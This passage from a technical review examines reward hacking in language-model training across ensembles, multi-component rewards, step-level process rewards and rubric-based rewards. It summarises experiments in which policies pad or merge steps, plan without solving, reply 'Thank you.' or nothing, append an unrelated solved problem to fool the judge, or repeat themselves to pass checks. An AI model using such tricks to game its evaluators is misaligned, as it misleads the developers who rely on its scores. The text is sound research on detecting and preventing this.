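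The case for more scores starts with averaging. Suppose $J$ scores all estimate the same quality, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two scores' errors is $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the error in their average:

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

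If the errors are uncorrelated, the average of ten scores has a tenth of the error variance of one score. If the correlation $\rho$ between each pair of errors is 0.5, the average has 55% of the variance, which makes the ten scores worth about 1.8 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more scores can never make the average worth more than two independent ones.

Exploitation depends on the error in the winning answer's score, which tends to be larger than the error in a typical answer's score. For best-of-*n* sampling with normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab proved that the winning answer's score overstates its quality on average by at most $\sqrt{2v \log n}$, apart from any offset that affects all answers to a prompt equally. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and *n* is 32, this limit is 2.6 points for one score, 0.8 for ten independent scores and 2.0 for ten scores with a correlation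 of 0.5.

An answer that must pass many checks has fewer ways to be bad, as Zhang and colleagues argued. If a poor answer had an independent 30% chance of passing each of ten checks, it would pass all ten about 6 times in a million. But if the same feature let it pass every check, the chance would stay at 30%. The argument also assumes that the reward depends on passing all the checks, whereas an average gives credit for each one separately.

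### What happened with ensembles

The most direct tests of averaging use *ensembles*, groups of reward models trained to do the same job. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) followed Gao and colleagues' design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the five small reward models trained on those labels differed only in their random seeds. The team combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

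Under best-of-*n* sampling with *n* up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When the team flipped a quarter of the labels, the gain was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not under the two more cautious rules. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced exploitation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

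Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, this test could not detect flaws in the labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. The team pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often ranked new answers differently. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

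This suggested that an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs would have less correlated errors. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 3-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-*n* sampling with such an ensemble beat the starting policy in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may share some of the errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed an advantage for ensembles, but it showed more exploitation during reinforcement learning.

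Some errors remained in every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward measured only whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, they became shorter and included fewer numbers. All five reward models scored these changes higher, so disagreement between their scores could not have given a warning.

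Afrin and Shihab proved that a shared error of this kind cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every reward model scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better, so distinguishing the two cases requires an outside measure.

Shared errors also limit the value of a larger ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three reward models because earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any error in that model looks like an error shared by all four.

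They also used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. The five together did 2.8 percentage points better than the average single model and overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. The answers came from a very small model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish between these methods.

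Unlike the members of an ensemble, the components of a finer reward measure different things, so their errors may be less correlated. But their disagreements are also less informative. If five models of overall quality disagree about an answer, some of them must be wrong, whereas an accuracy score and a clarity score may differ simply because the answer is accurate but unclear.

### Ten components and ten tricks

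The averaging formula describes answers from a fixed source. A policy in training changes its answers to get more reward, which leads it towards answers whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab note that their guarantees can fail because the errors may stop behaving as assumed once the policy adapts to them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happened to their ensembles, with all the members making the same wrong extrapolation far from the training data.

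Splitting a reward into more components reduces the gain from inflating any one of them, but it also gives a policy more components to inflate. If a reward averages ten equally weighted components, a trick that inflates one by a point without improving the answer raises the reward by 0.1. Inflating a single overall score by a point would raise it by 1. The policy can still gain that full point if it finds a separate trick to inflate each of the ten components by a point. If one trick, such as a confident tone, inflates all ten by a point, the reward also rises by 1, and the extra components give no protection.

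Under GRPO, a reward gain of 0.1 can have the same effect as a gain of 1 if the answers in a group differ only in the inflated component, as in Li and colleagues' brevity example.

Under a minimum rule, the reward is the lowest of the ten components. Inflating a component raises the reward only if that component is the lowest, and only until another becomes the lowest. If nine components are at 0.7 and one is at 0.4, adding 1 to the lowest raises the reward by 0.3, and adding 1 to any other has no effect. But real improvements to the other nine also do not raise the reward, and an error in the lowest score affects the whole reward.

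Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training lets each reward model add a different constant for each prompt, so the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest constant. They changed the training loss to prevent this, but still found the minimum generally worse than the mean, except with smaller reward models on one task, where it was slightly better. Coste and colleagues, who also used small reward models, found the minimum more useful when the labels were noisy. These results suggest that the minimum helps most when individual scores are unreliable, though both teams tested it on ensembles and not on components that measure different qualities.

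### What the reward leaves out

Averaging can't help with a quality that no component measures. Economists studied a similar problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered whether schools should pay teachers according to test results when the tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. In their model, a teacher divides effort between the two and does some of each even for a fixed salary. If the tests measure effort on basic skills without error, the best rate of pay for test results is

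$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The fraction is the amount of effort on higher-order thinking lost for each extra unit of effort on basic skills, and it comes from the teacher's cost of effort. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and the fraction is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If higher-order thinking is worth 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so paying for test results does more harm than good. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the fraction is negative and the best rate is above 1.

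Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best contract has no bonus. A building contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and care and courtesy, which the customer can't. If a job done without any care is worthless, and the contractor will do some work for a fixed fee, the customer should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time.

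The comparison with language models is loose, since a policy doesn't get tired. But an answer has limited space, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can change, so improving one quality can still worsen another. In Wu and colleagues' ablation, for example, removing the factuality reward led to blunt, invented answers that scored higher for relevance. Similarly, summaries became vaguer when Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded only factual consistency.

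In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to reward models. They assume that a policy divides limited effort among several qualities and responds partly to the reward and partly to the true goals, which it has learned to some extent. They prove that the policy never puts more effort than it should into a quality the reward doesn't score, and usually puts in less. The paper has no experiments.

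A small example in their model shows when another component helps. Three qualities matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The policy has 100 units of effort and gives equal weight to the reward and the true goals.

| Qualities the reward scores | Total quality |
|---|---|
| All three, correctly weighted | 17.3 |
| Two, correctly weighted | 16.7 |
| One, correctly weighted | 16.3 |
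| Two, one of them at five times its correct weight | 14.1 |

Scoring a second quality helps if its weight is right, but a badly overweighted component is worse than none.

Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however much the reward model takes into account. This is an unconvincing argument for finer rewards, because a policy trained on an overall score that weighted every quality correctly would have no reason to neglect any of them. Designs with separate components also usually combine them into one number before training. Components can make it easier to check what the reward covers, but they don't by themselves widen the coverage.

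Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, are more pessimistic. They assume that people always want more of every attribute, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that the reward measures some attributes perfectly but omits the rest. If optimisation settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could gain more reward by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

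How much this matters depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, each attribute added to an equally weighted reward raises the total, from 10 with one attribute to 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three, and the maximum of 20 with all four, at 5 each.

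Their main theorem covers cases in which an omitted attribute can fall much further, and in which pushing any attribute far enough makes the outcome either impossible or undesirable. Complete optimisation can then make the outcome arbitrarily bad even if the reward omits only one attribute, so a reward with nine of ten necessary components could still fail. However, the theorem concerns optimisation taken to its limit, and developers can stop RLHF much earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the omitted attributes stay fixed. A KL penalty has a similar purpose, but it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

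### Can any imperfect reward be completely safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. This is a stricter test of a proxy than the definitions of exploitation used so far, because the proxy fails if such a pair exists, even if training never reaches it.

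In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy sometimes scores a better plan the same as a worse one but never lower, so it is unhackable. If the proxy rewarded only the attic, it would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more.

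The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 50% of the time. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is equal for all of them. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the two rewards' weights produce different rankings and neither reward is equal for all policies, some small change to the policy will raise one expected reward and lower the other.

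If the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected that condition. The result could matter when a developer chooses among a few finished models, but reinforcement learning changes a policy's probabilities continuously, so it isn't limited to a finite list.

The theorem also applies to finer rewards, because combining any number of components by any rule still produces a single reward function. That function is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and the same is true of an overall score. The theorem does not show which of the two has more or worse errors, or which errors training is likely to find. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. The theorem may also not fully cover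 language models, since a model's weights may not be able to produce every small variation in its behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is more useful for comparing rewards. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this definition, a finer reward could be safe where a single score is not, or the reverse.

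### When do more components help?

Adding components helps most when the policy needs different tricks to inflate them. Scores from separate data or methods, such as a program's tests and a judge's view of its readability, are less likely to share errors than ten scores from one judge. Adding a component for a neglected quality gives the policy a reason to preserve that quality. Another measure of a quality already in the reward may reduce random error, but it also increases that quality's total weight.

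More components can make a reward harder or easier to exploit, depending on how far the policy has to change to inflate each score. Suppose the change needed to inflate any score by a point is a random number between 0 and 1. Fooling a single overall score then takes a change of 0.5 on average and gains a full point. With ten averaged components, fooling the three easiest takes a total change of about 0.55 and gains only 0.3 points. Ten components are therefore safer if they are as hard to fool as the overall score. But narrow components may be much easier to fool, for instance if one only checks whether an answer mentions a source. If each component took a change of 0.01 to fool, the policy could gain the full point with a total change of 0.1.

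The aggregation rule determines whether these small gains add up. With an average, the policy can collect them one at a time, and high scores on easy components can offset a failure on an important one. A minimum or a threshold can prevent this, but then an error in the lowest or deciding score affects the reward much more.

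## Why do policies exploit rewards for individual steps?

When a policy is rewarded for each reasoning step, it controls how many scores it receives, where each step ends and which steps to leave out, because it writes the steps itself. Policies have raised their reward by adding easy steps, by merging all their steps into one, and by skipping the step that solves the problem. By contrast, when a reward averages ten scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, the developers set the number of scores.

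### Choosing among finished solutions

A *process reward model* takes a problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step. It usually has the same design as an ordinary reward model, but its training labels mark whether each step is correct. These labels are expensive. Human annotators labelled 800,000 steps for PRM800K, the most widely used dataset, which covers only 12,000 mathematics problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, *ScalePRM*, 2025).

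Process reward models first proved useful in best-of-*n* sampling, which selects the solution whose lowest step score is highest. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used a similar rule to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen solution was correct for 62.6% of problems, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

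In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. They suggest that step scores are noisier, possibly because there are too few step labels. Cheng and colleagues also report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, listed process rewards among their unsuccessful attempts.

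One reason for the difference is that selection leaves the policy unchanged, whereas training makes solutions that benefit from a flaw in the step scores more likely. Another reason, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that selection typically uses the lowest step score, while reinforcement learning usually adds the scores up.

### Planning without solving

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own reward and all the rewards that follow, so the possible total grows with the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a nine-step solution from one of their training runs. The first three steps described a plan and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six carried it out and scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, with negative scores for the incorrect steps. By this rule, the planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six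 solving steps get negative credit, including the two correct ones. These figures leave out the KL penalty and the baseline that training subtracts. An update based on these credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Stopping after the plan would also have raised the solution's total from 2.54 to 2.71.

The policies soon learned to write plans without solving the problems. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps about which identities to use but never substituted any numbers. When a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained on summed step scores, its performance collapsed at about training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

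### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. If step $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that step's score, since the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing because they didn't affect the minimum.

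The team implemented this without changing the rest of the training code, which still adds up rewards. They only transformed the step scores first:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fractions sum to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest fraction. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the others become zero, so adding up the transformed scores gives the rule above. The team set $T$ to 0.1, the best of the three values they tried.

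Suppose a solution has three thinking steps that score 2 each and a solving step that scores 1. Padding the solution to ten thinking steps raises the sum of the scores from 7 to 21, but the minimum stays at 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the transformed scores add up to almost exactly 1 both before and after the padding. At a temperature of 1, padding would still raise their sum, from 1.52 to 1.79.

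Leaving out the solving step, by contrast, lowers the sum from 7 to 6 but raises the minimum from 1 to 2. In the nine-step solution, stopping after the plan would have raised the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. The minimum rule therefore removes the reward for padding but can increase the reward for leaving out steps.

Even so, the minimum rule prevented the early collapse into planning, probably because the policy can learn the benefit of omission only from solutions that stop early. Summed scores, by contrast, favour planning over solving even in updates from complete solutions. With the transformed scores, all nine steps in the example get negative credit, ranging from −0.05 to −0.32 for the first incorrect step. The update makes the whole failed solution less likely, much as a penalty for a wrong final answer would.

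### Empty answers and missing line breaks

Whenever Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, even with the minimum rule, the policy eventually exploited those scores. In the run with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this happened at about training step 270, when the trained reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to omit the solution and reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without seeing what comes next, so its score could not reflect that the phrase was the entire answer. The phrase scored well because it contained no mathematical mistake, and no later step followed to lower the minimum.

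Another exploit came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from rewards. An early version subtracted the average step reward once per step. If that average were 0.1, a ten-step solution would lose 1 point and a one-step solution only 0.1, even if their worst steps scored the same. The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines and wrote long solutions that counted as one step. Calculating the baseline by token instead of by step removed this incentive.

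To prevent empty answers, the team added a reward for correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen2.5 models.

| Training reward | 7B | Math-1.5B | Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 33.5 | 39.5 |
| Final answers, all problems | 43.8 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| Step scores only | 45.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
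| Step scores, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 43.3 | 53.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for Math-7B with step scores only, but its five results average 48.3, the same as training on final answers. Policies trained with step scores did learn faster, needing about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

These averages come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so the figures for runs that used only step scores leave out the later collapse. Adding final answers kept training stable, which matters more than the five-point gain for Math-7B. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a 40-problem test, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The smaller gains for the other two models were spread more evenly.

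Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems also didn't prevent exploitation when the team doubled the weight on the step scores. At training step 361, some long, highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive solutions as incorrect helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words. The process reward model also failed to detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

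### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues had similar problems with a different kind of process reward model, which explains in writing whether each step is correct and then judges the whole solution. They trained it without human labels or known answers. Another model checked each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct.

One of their rewards combined the verdict, $y$, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, with the share of steps marked correct, $k/n$:

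$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

When the reward was the average correctness of the steps, the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Padding raises the average because easy steps dilute the errors. If two of ten steps are wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.8, and adding ten trivial correct steps raises it to 0.9. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four rewards compared.

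Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each, while one correct step earned 1. Policies learned to put the entire solution into a single step.

The most successful design used step scores only to filter the credit assigned by the verdict on the whole solution. In a solution judged correct, the incorrect steps received no credit, and in a solution judged incorrect, the correct steps received no penalty. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for training on known answers. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this design also led to longer and longer solutions. The reward model missed most of the errors in long solutions, so the filter removed little of the credit.

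The most damaging exploit in these experiments did not depend on step scores. Policies learned to add an unrelated problem they could already solve after a failed solution, and the reward model judged the added problem instead. With both process reward models that Rahman and colleagues tested, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The same happened with a reward model that gave a verdict but no step scores, though not until about step 400. To prevent this, the team gave no reward unless the solution had exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

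### Giving credit for corrections

Scoring steps separately can also penalise useful behaviour. If a policy makes a mistake and then corrects it, the minimum rule still gives the whole solution the score of the mistake. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by training their Hierarchical Reward Model on pairs of consecutive steps as well as single steps. Each pair takes the label of its second step, so a mistake followed by a correct step counts as correct. Steps that annotators marked as neutral count as incorrect.

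The name "hierarchical reward model" is slightly misleading because the hierarchy exists only in the training data. Once trained, the model scores one step at a time, like any other process reward model.

To test it, the team had a 72-billion-parameter policy write several candidates for each step and used the reward model to choose one. With an ordinary process reward model, raising the number of candidates from 2 to 24 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 57.7%, a drop typical of exploitation. With the Hierarchical Reward Model, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 80.0%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests the test had about 90 problems. Even on a test that small, the final gap of 72 correct answers to 52 is large.

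The advantage was smaller when the training labels came from automatic search instead of people. With the automatic labels, accuracy generally rose with the number of candidates for both reward models. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and 512 candidates, the Hierarchical Reward Model reached 76.6% and the ordinary one 72.2%.

Wang and colleagues published this work in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a conference on language technology. They tested the reward model only in selection, not as a reward in reinforcement learning, because they say they lacked the computing power. The model is therefore untested against a policy that adapts to its scores.

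### Linking step rewards to the outcome

A sum can be safe from padding if no step can earn a positive reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate $h_t$, the chance that a solution first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was right until then. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

If the reward for each step is the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right, it is zero at best and otherwise negative. For three steps with estimated chances of 90%, 95% and 80%, the rewards add up to log(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8), or −0.38, which is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. Extra steps can only lower this total or leave it unchanged.

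When policies were trained by reinforcement learning with two other process reward models, the reward rose quickly, but answers became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. Training with the new reward remained stable, even without checking final answers. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.5%, compared with 42.2% for PURE without final answers and 43.7% for training on final answers alone. Almost half of the lead over training on final answers alone came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The reward formula does not discourage omitting steps, since a solution that stops early has fewer chances to go wrong, so the model's estimates must protect against this.

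Another approach is to update the step rewards as the policy changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, trained agents on tasks such as buying a specified product on a simulated shopping site. Their method, iStar, repeatedly retrains the reward model to score the current policy's successful attempts higher than its failures. It then rewards actions to which the retrained model gives a higher probability than the previous policy did. If a shortcut starts to cause failures, those failures become training data, so the shortcut should soon lose its reward.

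The agents also received a reward for the outcome. On the shopping task, they succeeded in 86.5% of attempts, compared with 77.4% when the same algorithm used only outcome rewards. On a visual box-pushing puzzle, the rates were 91.7% and 86.3%. The environments checked success on both tasks, so these gains are not just higher scores from the reward model.

### Fading out the step rewards

Step rewards may be useful early in training and harmful later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* on agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can use images and tools, on four types of task: selecting shots, ordering them, trimming them in a rough cut, and adding sound and transitions in a fine cut. The test tasks came from six films not in the training set.

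Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn, in which the agent could reason and call tools, as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), and the team averaged three such judgements. A separate grader scored the finished work. The training signal for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

The outcome term is the usual GRPO comparison of an attempt with other attempts at the same task, so it is the same for every turn in the attempt. The process term compares each turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. In one run, the process weight $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and then fell to zero by update 30. The table shows scores on the test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

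| Training reward | Selecting | Ordering | Rough cut | Fine cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome and constant process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome and fading process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

The agent trained with a constant weight on process rewards did worse than the one trained on outcome rewards alone on every task type except the fine cut. At selecting shots, it did worse than even the starting model. After update 30, its process scores kept rising while its outcome scores fell. It looked at more footage and reasoned longer, but often failed to deliver anything. It made 166 tool calls per attempt and ran out of turns or text in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 52 calls and 0.3% for the agent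 trained on outcomes alone.

The judging rules are a likely explanation for this. A turn that found new, relevant information could earn +1, while routine file operations earned 0, so another look at the footage could score higher than writing the file that completed the task. A summed reward can't be the cause, because each turn's process term depended only on that turn's score.

Fading out the process weight reduced the share of unfinished attempts to 6.2% and kept some of the habits that the process rewards had encouraged, such as frequent visual checks. But the benefit over outcome rewards alone was small except in the fine cut, which accounted for about 0.030 of the total gain of 0.034.

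Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine cut gained most because its attempts mixed good and bad turns. The starting model averaged 87 turns on this task, compared with 15 to 22 on the others. The process judge rated 17% of the fine cut's turns as good and 36% as bad, while in the shorter tasks good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. An outcome reward alone also reinforces the bad turns in a successful fine cut, whereas turn scores can distinguish them from the good ones. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it directly, and the same judge rated the turns and supplied the process rewards.

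The evidence for the fine cut is also the weakest of the four. Gemini 3.1 Pro provided both the outcome reward in training and the final score, with no other check on quality, so part of the gain could be exploitation of that grader. For selecting and ordering shots, a program compared the agent's work with the released trailer. Fading out the process rewards scored slightly lower than outcome rewards alone on selection and higher on ordering. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

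## Do checklists of criteria resist exploitation better than a single score?

A policy that earns a reward for each step can add easy steps to collect more reward. With a rubric, developers fix the list of criteria for each prompt before training, so the policy can't add easy ones. But it can still write answers that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion, or answers that meet the criteria but are poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A better judge reduces the first problem but not the second, because it still scores only the criteria in the rubric.

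### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely mistake to avoid), and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

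$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale.

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose an answer is the full 780.

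| Criterion (shortened) | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
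| Says what the blood values indicate | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The answer earns 2.7 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.51, even though its advice could harm the patient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the problem is adding up the criteria, because points from easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one.

Rubrics can supplement a correctness check, or stand in for one on open-ended tasks, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of rubrics in science, medicine, instruction following and the training of agents. Its example for agents is Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In K2's training, a model weighed the criteria by its own judgement instead of adding up their scores.

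### Does a rubric work better than a single rating?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one comparison, they trained it on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single rating | 23.9% |
| Single rating, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
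| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0. However, in every rubric run the judge read the criteria and then gave one rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues found worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts. Their results therefore show that a checklist improves a judge's single score, but not that many scores are better than one.

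In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have done well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this problem, and on it the best rubric method beat the single rating by up to 7% (relative).

The score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model that wrote the rubrics was poor at predicting which mistakes a policy would make. If so, these rubrics gave little protection against new kinds of bad answer.

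### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues, who presented *Chasing the Tail* at ICLR 2026, argue that exploitation comes mainly from a reward's failure to distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones. Their theory assumes that an answer's score depends only on its true quality, though the reward may rank some levels of quality in the wrong order. It puts both score and quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with the starting policy's answers spread evenly along it. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of an answer with score $u$ by an amount proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. The average quality after training is then

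$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63% of what the trained policy writes.

With this value of $\beta$, a perfect reward raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.90. A reward that ranks the worse half of the answers backwards does just as well, but one that ranks the better half backwards raises it only to 0.60. As the penalty weakens, average quality under this last reward rises to about 0.63 and then falls back towards 0.5, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

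The theory assumes that the score depends only on quality, so it leaves out a common kind of exploit. A reward model that overrates lists, for example, can give different scores to two equally good answers. Ranking the best answers correctly is also a demanding condition, because no poor answer can score as highly as they do. The argument doesn't favour rubrics in particular, since a single score that ranked the best answers correctly would work equally well.

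The practical case for rubrics is that their criteria, such as "recommends urgent imaging", are about content. A weak policy rarely writes excellent answers, so developers have to get examples from stronger models, and a preference model trained on those examples may learn the stronger models' style instead.

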